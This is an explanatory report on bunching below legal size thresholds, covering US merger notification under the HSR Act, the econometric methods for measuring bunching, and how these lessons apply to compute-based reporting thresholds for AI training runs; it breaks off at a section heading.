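# Bunching below reporting thresholds: mergers, firms and AI training runs

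## What does bunching below a legal threshold mean?

In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, a US medical-device company, bought a smaller firm, JC Medical, for $115 million plus milestone payments. If the deal's value had exceeded $119.5 million, US law would have required the buyer and seller to notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before closing.

Bunching is an excess of cases just below (or above) a legal threshold, compared with the number there would be without the rule. One deal at $115 million isn't evidence of bunching, since some companies are worth that much. But if deals slightly under the threshold were much more common than deals slightly over it, year after year, ordinary pricing would be a poor explanation, and some buyers and sellers would probably be arranging their deals to stay below. Economists look for bunching in merger prices, payrolls and tax returns. It is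 now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because legislators have begun to set thresholds on the computation used to train a model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Edwards, the buyer, and Genesis MedTech, the seller, had structured their deal to avoid review. The companies agreed in July 2026 to pay $12 million but deny wrongdoing. The Cooley law firm's note *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) describes this as the largest civil penalty ever for a failure to file.

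### Why laws draw lines by size

The statute in that case is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), which lets the antitrust agencies examine large mergers before they close. It leaves small mergers out, as a great many laws leave out small firms or small transactions. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), sets out the economic case. The cost of complying with a rule has a fixed part and a part that depends on size:

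Total cost = fixed cost + f(size)

The fixed cost of complying with a rule becomes smaller relative to a firm or transaction as its size grows. Bradford imagines an agency that orders makers of basketball shoes to limit how high the wearer can jump. Every maker has to study the rule and redesign its shoes, which costs the same whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million. Only the cost of extra material depends on output. A fixed cost of $100,000 would be 10 percent of a $1 million transaction but 0.1 percent of a $100 million one. The benefit of regulating generally shrinks as size falls, so below some size the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

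A threshold can also help the antitrust agencies, because notices of small deals can weaken their capacity to monitor the rest (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, 2023). Congress relied on similar reasoning in 2000, when it raised the HSR threshold from $15 million to $50 million. As *Stealth Mergers* (2024) points out, the case for a threshold assumes that small mergers seldom raise serious antitrust concerns. A low-priced deal can still raise them. JC Medical's price was low by the standards of large mergers, but according to the FTC it was one of only two companies with a certain type of heart-valve device in US clinical trials, and Edwards tried to buy the other one a day later.

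A legal threshold matters most to those near it, because a small adjustment there can remove an entire duty. A buyer and seller can bring a $120 million deal under a $119.5 million threshold by cutting the price by less than half a percent. A $500 million deal would need a price cut of more than three quarters, and a $20 million deal is already exempt.

### Growth across the exempt band, and bunching at its edge

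An exemption can also change behaviour far from the threshold, because it applies to every size the rule leaves out (the exempt band). If companies expect no review of any merger below $50 million, they may go ahead with mergers at $5 million or $30 million that the prospect of review would have stopped, without having to lower the price to qualify. This effect is easy to mistake for bunching, which occurs only just below the threshold and consists largely of deals that would otherwise have happened at a slightly higher value.

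Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), a theoretical paper about rules that exempt small firms, describes both effects. Exemption shifts additional harmful activity to exempt firms. In one version of the model, firms of intermediate efficiency also cluster exactly at the threshold, while the most efficient produce above it and accept regulation, and the least efficient produce below it.

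The counts in the following table are invented. They suppose a law that requires notice of every merger worth $50 million or more.

| Deal value | No threshold | Exempt-band growth only | Bunching only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10–20 million | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| $20–30 million | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| $30–40 million | 120 | 144 | 120 |
| $40–50 million | 100 | 120 | 130 |
| **Threshold** | | | |
| $50–60 million | 85 | 85 | 55 |
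| $60–70 million | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All deals | 730 | 844 | 730 |

The "no threshold" column serves as the counterfactual distribution, an estimate of how sizes would be spread if the threshold did not exist. Exempt-band growth raises every count below $50 million by a fifth, adding 114 deals, and leaves the counts above unchanged. Bunching keeps the total at 730 but moves 30 deals from just above the threshold to just below it. The 30 extra deals just below are the excess mass, and the shortfall of 30 just above is the missing mass.

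Comparing only the two rows on either side of the threshold would be misleading. Under exempt-band growth, the count falls from 120 to 85 at $50 million, a steeper drop than the fall from 100 to 85 without a threshold, even though nobody has adjusted a price. Bunching produces a more local pattern. The count rises from 120 to 130 just below the threshold, where it should be falling, then drops to 55, which is lower than the count for even larger deals. In real data nobody can observe the "no threshold" column, and most of the difficulty in measuring bunching is in reconstructing it.

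An authority that finds no pile-up therefore cannot conclude that its exemption has had no effect, because the 114 additional deals in the table don't create a pile-up. A conspicuous pile-up may also not be the larger problem. The remedies for bunching and for additional deals differ too. If the legislature lowers the threshold to $30 million, the agencies again see deals between $30 million and $50 million, including the additional ones, but companies that bunched below the old threshold can start bunching below the new one.

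### Real responses, reporting responses and splitting

A case can end up just below a threshold in several ways. Several French labour rules, for example, apply from 50 employees. A firm that would otherwise have 52 workers makes a real response if it lets three people go or never hires them. It makes a reporting response if it keeps all 52 but declares 49, or adopts a way of counting that yields 49. The owner can also split the business into two companies of 26 people each, both truthfully below the threshold.

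In 2010, Jerusalem's property tax in one zone was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres, and 54.70 shekels on every square metre of a larger flat. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of tax thresholds, reports an anecdote that some people bought two adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them. A single flat of 160 square metres would owe 8,752 shekels a year, while two flats of 80 square metres would owe about 6,509 between them for the same living space. The FTC's allegation against Edwards is similar. Edwards agreed to invest $25 million in the seller alongside the $115 million purchase, and the agency added the two sums to get a total above the threshold.

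These routes can look identical in a chart of firm sizes or deal values, but they leave the regulator with different problems. A real response makes the firm smaller, which usually reduces any harm that grows with its size, but the jobs or output that the firm gave up are lost. Kaplow shows that even this case is hard to judge, because a firm that shrinks to escape regulation does more harm per unit of output but produces fewer units, so the net effect can go either way.

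In a reporting response, the activity stays the same size, but the number reported to the authority is false or flattering. Audits can find this if the authority has independent evidence to check the number against. Auditing each part of a split activity separately will not uncover the splitting, because every part is accurately described. The authority needs a rule for adding the parts together, or an anti-avoidance rule, under which it ignores arrangements made to escape a duty and applies the duty to the substance of what was done.

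Based on earlier work on taxes, Slemrod expects people to change the timing of transactions most readily, their accounting less readily, and real choices, such as how much to work or save, least readily. He thinks much of the evidence is consistent with this ranking but considers the explanation for it unsettled. If the ranking holds for other thresholds, a sharp pile-up would more often come from changes in paperwork than from real reductions in size. The two can be hard to separate, though. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back, a real change to the vehicle that still gave buyers more or less a car.

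### Notches and kinks

The strength of a threshold's effect on behaviour depends on how costs change there. Shaviro (2010) gives a deliberately silly example of a 10 percent income tax that applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more, but applies to all of their income. Someone whose income rises from $99,999.99 to $100,000 pays $10,000 in tax for one more cent of pay. This threshold is a notch, because the total cost jumps there. If the 10 percent applied only to income above $100,000, the next dollar would add ten cents of tax and the total would rise without a jump. The threshold would then be a kink, where only the rate on further units changes. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) defines a kink as an abrupt change in the slope of the set of available choices and a notch as an abrupt change in its level.

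Kinks and notches can both produce bunching, but Slemrod explains that a notch should also leave a hole in the distribution just above the threshold. Under Shaviro's tax, a person who earns $105,000 keeps $94,500, which is less than someone who stopped just short of $100,000. Earning more leaves a person better off only once income passes about $111,111, so in theory nobody should choose an income between $100,000 and that figure. Slemrod adds that this assumes people calculate correctly and can adjust freely. In practice many cannot fine-tune their income, and the hole partly fills up.

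The HSR threshold, $133.9 million for 2026, is a notch because only deals above it incur a filing fee. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists the lowest fee as $35,000, less than 0.03 percent of the price of a deal just over the threshold. Filing also starts a waiting period, generally 30 days according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The delay and the chance of an objection are probably a larger burden than the fee. In the Edwards case, the FTC alleged that the company feared a significant delay.

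Reporting duties are almost inherently notches, because a company either files or does not. Slemrod's example is Schedule M-3, a detailed reconciliation of accounting profit with taxable income that US corporations must file once their assets exceed $10 million. There is no obvious way to phase in such a form as a company's assets grow.

### Training compute, declaration thresholds and compute caps

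Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as it processes data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measures a total, while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, and 10^26 is ten times 10^25. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

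A declaration threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer must report a training run to an authority. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required notice above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler favour such thresholds partly because compute is roughly proportional to spending, so a compute threshold spares small developers, which is the reason Bradford gives for exemptions in general. They also point out that there is no standard method of counting compute. The Act's preamble includes the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, while they would leave it out. They estimate that fine-tuning usually uses around 1 percent as much compute as the main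 run, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Under a 10^26 threshold, a developer whose main run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and whose fine-tuning added 14 percent would have to report only if fine-tuning counted, because the total would be 1.03 × 10^26.

A compute cap is an amount of training compute, higher than the reporting threshold, that no run may exceed. Neither the EU Act nor the US order set one, but caps appear in proposals for international agreements on AI. Suppose a treaty put the declaration threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the cap at 10^27. Developers would not have to declare runs below 10^25, would have to declare runs between the two figures, and could not lawfully exceed 10^27. Bunching just below the cap would be unsurprising even if every developer were honest, because those who wanted larger runs would have to stop there. Bunching just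 below the declaration threshold would suggest that some developers preferred not to declare, because larger runs would still have been lawful.

This report examines whether AI developers would keep training runs just below a declaration threshold, whether anyone could see it, and what it would show. Most of the evidence comes from older thresholds, so the report starts with the methods for measuring bunching. It then covers US mergers, both after the threshold rose in 2001 and at prices just below it, and the law on deals built to avoid notification. Next it covers French firms near 50 employees and other reporting rules, including some where no bunching appeared. The last part compares these cases with AI training runs, including developers' incentives, the data on the size of runs, and how a treaty body could respond.

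## How is bunching measured, and what can its size reveal?

To measure bunching, analysts usually estimate the counterfactual distribution by fitting a flexible curve to the observed sizes a little away from the threshold and extending it across the threshold. This standard approach, described in *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (Lu, Wang and Xie, 2024), assumes that the distribution would have been smooth at the threshold without the rule.

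### Fitting the counterfactual distribution

The analyst sorts cases into bins by their distance from the threshold, so that no bin straddles it. She then fits a curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts in the bins outside the excluded range, which is the area near the threshold where people may have shifted their cases. Within the excluded range, the gaps between the observed counts and the curve give the excess mass below the threshold and the missing mass above it.

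The result depends heavily on which curve the analyst fits. In the earlier example, an invented law requires notice of mergers worth $50 million or more, and 30 deals move from just above that figure to just below it. An analyst who has only the observed counts might fit either of two curves.

| Deal value | Observed | Straight line | Quadratic | True counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10–20 million | 200 | not used | 199 | 200 |
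| $20–30 million | 150 | not used | 153 | 150 |
| $30–40 million | 120 | 120 | 118 | 120 |
| $40–50 million (excluded) | 130 | 105 | 93 | 100 |
| $50–60 million (excluded) | 55 | 90 | 79 | 85 |
| $60–70 million | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Excess mass | | 25 | 37 | 30 |
| Missing mass | | 35 | 24 | 30 |

The straight line joins the nearest usable bin on each side. The quadratic is the best fit to all four usable bins and comes within about three deals of each. Neither looks unreasonable, but the line understates the excess mass by a sixth and the quadratic overstates it by almost a quarter.

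The analyst can check a curve by comparing the excess mass below the threshold with the missing mass above it. The two should be equal if the rule only moves deals and cancels none, and neither curve meets that condition. She can adjust the curve until they match, but this constraint is wrong if some companies abandon their deals because of the rule, since the missing mass then exceeds the excess.

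Analysts often divide the excess mass by the height of the counterfactual distribution. Here the true counterfactual has 8.5 deals per $1 million just above the threshold, so dividing the excess mass of 30 deals by 8.5 gives about $3.5 million. The excess is as large as it would be if every deal worth between $50 million and $53.5 million had moved below the threshold.

Counts also vary by chance. If deals arrive independently, a bin expected to hold 100 will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100, so 30 extra deals are unlikely to be chance. With a tenth as many deals, 3 extra where 10 are expected would be unremarkable. To put a margin of error on the excess mass, analysts commonly shuffle the gaps between curve and counts among the bins, refit the curve many times and see how much the estimate varies. This measures the noise around one type of curve, but not the uncertainty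 about which type to use.

The standard methods can also find too much bunching. In *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, Marx (2018) showed that they rejected the hypothesis of no bunching too often in simulations based on household income data and overestimated bunching among charities. One source of bias is that the same household or charity appears year after year at a similar size, so its records aren't independent.

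### McCrary's density test and placebo thresholds

Before estimating the size of a pile-up, an analyst can test whether the distribution jumps at the threshold. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007; journal version 2008) introduced the usual test. McCrary designed it for studies that estimate a programme's effect by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off. This comparison can mislead if people choose their side. In McCrary's example, a doctor randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a real drug only to those in room A. If some patients learn of the plan, room A will become crowded.

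The test starts with a histogram that has very narrow bins. On each side of the cut-off separately, McCrary then fits a weighted straight line to the heights of the bins within a certain distance (the bandwidth), with the most weight on the nearest. Each line gives an estimate of the distribution's height at the cut-off, f− from below and f+ from above. The measure of the jump and its approximate standard error are

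θ = ln f+ − ln f−

standard error = √[(4.8 / nh) × (1/f+ + 1/f−)]

where n is the number of cases and h the bandwidth. Since n × h × f is roughly the number of cases within the bandwidth on one side, the formula shows how much data the test needs. With 100 cases on each side the standard error is about 0.31, and a gap reaches significance at the usual 5 percent level only if one side is about 1.8 times as dense as the other. With 1,000 cases on each side, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough.

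McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote, expecting sorting in only one. In contested elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, he found no significant jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins, as expected if voters cannot coordinate on a precise margin. In roll-call votes inside the House, where members know each other's votes and can trade them, he found strong evidence of a jump at the threshold for passing. Choosing the bandwidth required judgement even for the election data. His automatic rule suggested 0.13, but that seemed to smooth the distribution too much, so he used 0.02.

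The test can miss manipulation that runs in both directions. In McCrary's example, teachers lower the marks of some pupils who would benefit from summer school and raise the marks of an equal number who would not, so the number on each side of the pass mark stays the same. Growth across the exempt band also produces a significant jump, so such a jump does not prove bunching.

Round numbers cause a similar problem, because people often settle on a price of $50 million whether or not a law mentions that figure. To check for this, the analyst repeats the whole procedure at placebo thresholds, which are sizes where no rule changes. If $40 million and $60 million show pile-ups as large as the one at $50 million, the law is probably not the cause. Using several placebos also helps to check the margin of error. A test at the 5 percent level should raise about one false alarm in 20, so five alarms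 at 20 placebo thresholds would suggest that the stated uncertainty is too small. The analyst can also test the real threshold in years before the rule existed. Alvero (2022), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, applies both checks to US banks, using the years before the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 tightened bank regulation for the second.

### From tax elasticities to the cost of a rule

Economists developed bunching estimators to learn how strongly people respond to taxes. They wanted to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that a taxpayer keeps rises by 1 percent. In 2010, Emmanuel Saez showed how to estimate it from a kink, an income K above which the tax rate on further income is higher. People who would otherwise have earned slightly more than K stop there. Dividing the excess number of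 people at K by the height of the counterfactual distribution gives the largest reduction in income among them, and comparing that reduction with the change in the tax rate gives the elasticity.

One of Saez's cases was the income at which married couples in the 1960s began to owe US federal income tax, where the marginal rate rose from zero to about 16 percent. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) reworked this case in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, using an income scale that puts the kink at $20,000. With Saez's method they obtained an elasticity of 0.157 in one version, close to his preferred 0.17. At an elasticity of 0.157, the last couple to bunch would have given up about $500 of income, or 2.5 percent, in response to a 16 percent fall in what they kept from each extra dollar.

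Saez's formula in effect treats the counterfactual distribution as a straight line across the kink. In their 2011 study of Danish tax records, Chetty and his co-authors replaced the line with a polynomial and required the total number of taxpayers to be the same with and without the kink. In the 2009 working-paper version, *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues report that larger kinks produced larger measured elasticities. They attribute this to the cost of changing jobs or hours, which means a small tax change isn't worth the search. By the same reasoning, a rule may impose a small burden without causing any bunching.

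Kleven and Waseem (2012) extended the bunching method to notches in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, using Pakistani tax records. In a 2016 review, Kleven described a surge in such work and its spread beyond taxation. He linked the surge to the growing availability of administrative data.

For a reporting rule the analyst usually wants to know what the rule costs those it covers. Suppose it applies to firms larger than T. A firm that would like to be of size n can stay there and pay F, the cost of complying, or it can shrink to T. Being slightly smaller than the best size costs a firm little, but the loss grows faster as the firm moves further away, so let shrinking cost (k/2)(n − T)², where k is a constant. The firm shrinks if

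(k/2)(n − T)² < F, that is, if n < T + √(2F/k)

With k = 1 and F = 8, every firm that would otherwise have been up to 4 units above the threshold T reduces its size to T. With 10 firms per unit of size, the excess mass is 40 firms.

An analyst who knows k can work backwards from the bunching to F. If k is 1, an excess mass of 40 and a counterfactual height of 10 give a distance of 40 / 10 = 4, so F = ½ × 1 × 4² = 8. Without k, she can only estimate F relative to the cost of shrinking. The same excess mass would imply F = 16 if k were 2. In tax studies, the analyst knows the cost of crossing the threshold from the tax schedule and estimates how readily people adjust. With a reporting duty, the cost of crossing is also unknown, so she needs outside evidence on how costly it is to adjust.

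If half the firms cannot adjust, perhaps because their staff have long contracts, the excess mass falls to 20 and the inferred distance to 2. The naive estimate of F is then ½ × 2² = 2, a quarter of its true value. The error is so large because the estimate depends on the square of the excess mass.

The hole above the threshold can be used to correct for firms that fail to bunch. Kleven and Waseem's published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), combines the pile-up below a notch with the number of people found where nobody should choose to be, such as just above $100,000 under Shaviro's imaginary tax. Anyone still there presumably cannot adjust or has not noticed. In the example, the analyst would expect 10 firms in the first unit above T but find 5. She would conclude that half the firms are stuck, double the excess mass from 20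 to 40 and recover F = 8.

This correction works less well for reporting duties than for taxes. Anyone can calculate from a tax schedule which incomes make no sense, but the five remaining firms may find a reporting duty painless. If half the firms faced a cost of 8 and the other half none, the data would look the same and the corrected estimate would still be 8, although the average cost would be 4.

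### The dispute over what bunching can identify

All of these calculations need the counterfactual height just above the threshold, which nobody observes. For example, an excess mass of 40 is consistent with a height of 20 firms per unit, moves of up to 2 units and F = 2. It is also consistent with 10 firms per unit, moves of up to 4 units and F = 8, or with 5 firms per unit, moves of up to 8 units and F = 32.

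Blomquist and colleagues proved that for any observed distribution of incomes with a pile-up at a kink, and any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences would produce exactly those data. The pile-up gives one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the number of people who would have liked to earn amounts near the kink. If preferences vary smoothly, a pile-up exactly at a kink still shows that people respond to incentives, but its size doesn't show how strongly.

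Saez and Kleven defended the straight-line assumption by arguing that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this argument is circular, because the length of the interval depends on the elasticity the analyst is trying to estimate. They regard the polynomial as one guess among many about a region where the data contain no information. To see how much the guesses matter, they applied both methods to the 1960s tax data, varying how much income they excluded on each side of the kink. They also calculated bounds, assuming only that the density of preferences across the gap stays between its values at the two edges.

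| Excluded on each side of the kink | Saez method | Chetty method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 | 1.516 |

The estimate from Saez's method more than quadruples as the range widens, and analysts generally choose the range by looking at a chart. Blomquist and colleagues thought the kink might still affect incomes more than $2,000 away from it, but not more than $4,000 away.

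Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree that a kink alone cannot identify the elasticity but are more hopeful that analysts can still estimate it. They either limit how steeply the unseen distribution may rise or fall, which gives a range of possible elasticities, or use taxpayers' characteristics to predict that distribution. For self-employed married people receiving the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low earners, the usual straight-line approximation gives an elasticity of 0.77. Their lower bound is 0.48, and their estimate based on characteristics is 0.55. In a standard model of taxation, an elasticity of 0.77 would justify a top tax rate of 37 percent, and one of 0.48 would justify 48 percent. For unmarried self-employed people, their methods gave stable estimates. They recommend routinely running all the available methods.

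Notches are more informative, at least in theory. Bertanha and colleagues show that the width of the empty interval above a notch identifies the response without assuming anything about the shape of the unseen distribution. In the firm example, a gap that ends 4 units above T indicates that F = 8, whether each unit would have contained 5 firms or 20. Blomquist and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that the result depends on a particular model of preferences and that real data generally show no clean gap. For a reporting duty, k is still needed to convert the width into a cost.

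Another remedy is to check the assumed curve against a distribution that the rule did not affect. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) proposes using the sizes people chose before a reform introduced or moved the threshold, or those in a place without one. This is probably the most useful advice for reporting rules, because legislatures do move thresholds, but the analyst has to believe that nothing else changed in the meantime. The paper also shows that an analyst who assumes only that the counterfactual distribution declines across the threshold, which is plausible for large incomes or large firms, gets a lower bound on the average response but no upper bound.

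Reporting thresholds avoid one difficulty that affects kinks. Lu and colleagues point out that a higher tax rate on further income gives everyone above the kink a reason to earn less, including people far from it, which distorts the bins used to fit the curve. In the firm example, a firm that would like to be 20 units larger than T pays F and keeps that size, so the bins well above the threshold are unaffected. The bins below the threshold may still be inflated if the exemption encourages activity across the whole exempt band.

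More data would not settle the dispute. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, calculates how precise any estimate from a kink can be if the analyst assumes only a limited degree of smoothness. Leaving aside constants, and with a ceiling of 1, the error in the elasticity is at best about

√[(γ + d) / (n × d²)] + d^s

Here n is the number of people, d the size of the kink, γ the share who would be recorded exactly at the threshold anyway, and s a number up to 1 that describes how smooth the counterfactual distribution is. The first term is sampling noise. The second comes from the unobserved interval and does not depend on n. With 10,000 people, s = 1, no background cluster and a kink of 0.1, the terms are about 0.03 and 0.1, so a larger sample would barely help. With a kink of 0.01, they are about 0.1 and 0.01, and sampling noise is the larger term because few people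 bunch. If 5 percent of people would be recorded at the threshold regardless, the first term rises from 0.1 to about 0.24.

Huang also shows that the conventional margin of error can fail when bunchers are rare. If nobody in the sample happens to bunch, the standard formula gives an estimate of zero with a margin of zero, which falsely suggests certainty that there was no response. His alternative gives wide intervals in such cases.

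### Noisy sizes and fuzzy bunching

Estimates also go wrong when the analyst's figures differ from the ones that determine whether the rule applies. A firm may keep its legally defined headcount at the threshold while a commercial database records a slightly higher or lower number. The spike then spreads over several bins and partly fills the hole above the threshold.

In the example where 40 firms move down to T and F is 8, if each recorded size is off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability, the excess recorded at or below T drops from 40 to 18. This happens because some of the bunched firms appear above the threshold and the shortage of firms above it partly spreads below. Dividing 18 by 10 gives a distance of 1.8 and an F of about 1.6, a fifth of its true value. A wider excluded range would recover more of the spike, but the curve would have to cross a longer stretch without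 data.

Alvero's alternative, which he calls fuzzy bunching, uses the cumulative distribution, the number of firms at or below each size. When firms shrink to T, this number rises above its counterfactual between T and the largest size from which firms came down, which creates a bulge. In the example the bulge is a triangle that is 40 firms high at T, where all the bunched firms have been added, and falls to zero 4 units above T. Its area is ½ × 40 × 4 = 80, which is also the total amount by which the 40 firms shrank, an average of 2 units each. Random errors that average zero blur the bulge's outline but on average leave its area at 80. In this model F equals k times the area divided by the counterfactual height, and 80 divided by 10 gives 8 again.

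Alvero adds that the method is easier to use when data are sparse because it does not estimate the height of the distribution bin by bin. It also reduces the error in the example if half the firms cannot adjust. The area falls to 40 and the estimate of F falls to 4, which is half the true figure rather than a quarter.

The analyst still has to supply a counterfactual, this time for the cumulative distribution, so the objections of Blomquist and colleagues also apply. The errors in the data must also average to zero. If a database leaves out part-time staff, it records many firms as smaller than they are, and the analyst could mistake the resulting shift for bunching.

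## What happened to US mergers when the reporting threshold rose in 2001?

In February 2001 the size above which companies must report a merger to the US antitrust agencies rose from $15 million to $50 million, so analysts can compare deals in that range before and after the change. Mergers within the same industry became much more common, and the increase was spread across the newly exempt range rather than bunched just below $50 million.

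### Midnight mergers and the duty to notify

A court can stop a proposed merger much more easily than it can separate companies that have already combined. Before 1976, companies with a legally doubtful deal therefore benefited from closing it quickly and quietly, then prolonging the lawsuit. These deals became known as midnight mergers. In an example from the economist Thomas Wollmann, cited in Stapp (2019), *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

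The HSR Act lets the agencies act while the companies are still separate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains. In most reportable deals, both buyer and seller must send the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) information about the deal, their businesses and their industry. During the waiting period, either agency can issue a "second request" for documents, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply. It can also ask a federal court to stop the merger. Second requests are uncommon. The law firm Epstein Becker Green counts 41 among 2,006 reported transactions in fiscal year 2025.

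Companies don't have to report an exempt merger, but it can still be unlawful, and the agencies can challenge it even after it closes if they find out about it. The assumption that small mergers do little harm is weakest in small markets, as Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* points out. Dialysis is a $100 billion industry in the United States, but patients use nearby clinics, so a local market may consist of two facilities worth $3–5 million each.

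### Why the old threshold appears as $10 million or $15 million

The FTC and DOJ report for fiscal year 2001 gives the old threshold as $15 million, while the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) gives it as $10 million. Both figures have a basis in the law, because the deal's price was only one of the tests for whether it had to be reported.

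The Act also had a test for the size of the companies. Roughly, one side needed at least $100 million in sales or assets and the other at least $10 million. A purchase of 15 percent or more of a company's shares could also be reportable at a price of $15 million or less. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), therefore describes the old threshold as "$10-15 million". He reasons that companies sell on average for about the value of their assets, so a $10 million asset test works much like a $10 million price threshold.

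The reform abolished the 15 percent test, which made $50 million an absolute floor. It kept the company-size test for deals between $50 million and $200 million. Since the 2005 fiscal year, the thresholds have risen with gross national product. The main threshold reached $70.9 million in 2013, according to PYMNTS, and $101 million in 2022. According to Mondaq's *2026 Updates To HSR And Interlocking Directorate Thresholds*, the latest increase was 6 percent, from $126.4 million to $133.9 million.

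### How far notifications fell

The FTC and DOJ received notice of 4,926 transactions in the 2000 fiscal year and 2,376 in 2001, a fall of 52 percent. The 2001 fiscal year began in October 2000, so the old threshold still applied for its first four months. If companies reported deals at the previous year's pace until the end of January, about 1,640 of the 2,376 notices came before the change. That leaves about 730 for the remaining eight months, or 92 a month, which is 78 percent below the previous year's 410 a month.

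Wollmann puts the fall at 70 percent. He used the same official counts but converted them to calendar years, so only one month of 2001 came under the old rules. He also removed purchases of small stakes and some filings by newly formed companies, though he reports nearly the same drop in the raw counts. A figure of 79 percent also circulates, and comparing 2000 with a full later year would probably produce it. These percentages are compatible because they cover different periods.

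None of them isolates the effect of the threshold. The total value of reported deals fell from about $3 trillion to about $1 trillion between the two fiscal years. Even if all 2,550 missing deals had been worth $50 million each, they would account for only $128 billion of the drop. Large mergers, which companies still had to report, must also have become fewer or smaller.

### More mergers within industries

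Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) compared several kinds of deal to separate the effect of the reform from the merger cycle. His sample contains over 57,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011, an average of 3,180 a year. It excludes banks, which face other antitrust reviews, and types of deal that the Act exempts regardless of size.

He called a deal never-exempt if its price, or the target's sales or assets, came to at least $50 million. Companies had to report these deals throughout the period. Newly exempt deals were smaller but large enough to be reportable before 2001. He classed a deal as a horizontal merger if the buyer and the target had the same four-digit code in the Standard Industrial Classification, a US government list of industries.

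Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. The count of investigations is partly an estimate. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) explains that he could see how many inquiries the DOJ made into unreported mergers but not how many the FTC made, so he doubled the DOJ's number. Doubling is reasonable because the two agencies brought nearly equal numbers of merger enforcement actions over the period (411 and 414).

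He estimated the effect on mergers by taking three differences. Let H be the change in the yearly number of horizontal mergers after 2001 and N the change in the number of other mergers. Then

effect = (H − N among newly exempt deals) − (H − N among never-exempt deals)

Subtracting N removes the effect of anything that changed small deals of every kind, such as a recession. Subtracting the never-exempt group removes the effect of anything that made companies more eager to buy others in their industry, whatever the size of the deal. Among newly exempt mergers, horizontal and other deals rose and fell together before 2001 and diverged afterwards. There was no such divergence among never-exempt mergers.

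Wollmann estimates that the higher threshold led to 324 additional horizontal mergers a year, about a tenth of the yearly average for mergers of all kinds in the sample. To check whether very large deals made a poor comparison group, he dropped every deal above $150 million, which halved that group. He also dropped software companies, which account for about 10 percent of exempt horizontal mergers. Neither step changed the result much.

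To convert this into output, he multiplied the number of extra mergers by the average revenue of the companies bought:

324 mergers × 10 years × $16.36 million = $53.0 billion

The appendix has $15.42 million at this step, but the stated total follows only from $16.36 million, which appears later in the appendix. A second method takes the extra value of deals, about $9.0 billion a year, and converts it into revenue at 67 cents per dollar of price, which gives $60.6 billion over ten years. Both methods assume that companies whose revenue is in the database resemble those whose revenue is missing.

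Accounts of the study often quote a larger number, over $400 billion. The exact figure is $407 billion, about 2 percent of revenue in the industries covered, and it should not be read as the effect of the reform. It adds together all horizontal mergers in the exempt size classes between 1994 and 2011, including 29,239 that were too small to report even under the old rules. With an average revenue of $8.15 million, these account for about $238 billion of the total. (The appendix attaches the two averages to the wrong groups in this calculation, but its total is correct only with the larger average for newly exempt deals.)

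Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to lost deterrence. Before 2001, companies often did not propose a merger with a competitor if they expected the agencies to scrutinise it. Nobody can observe deals that companies never proposed, but the counts of blocked mergers support his reading. The agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the reform and 9 a year after it, across all sizes. Even if they had blocked none after the reform, that could not have produced 324 more mergers.

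### Growth across the band, not a spike at $50 million

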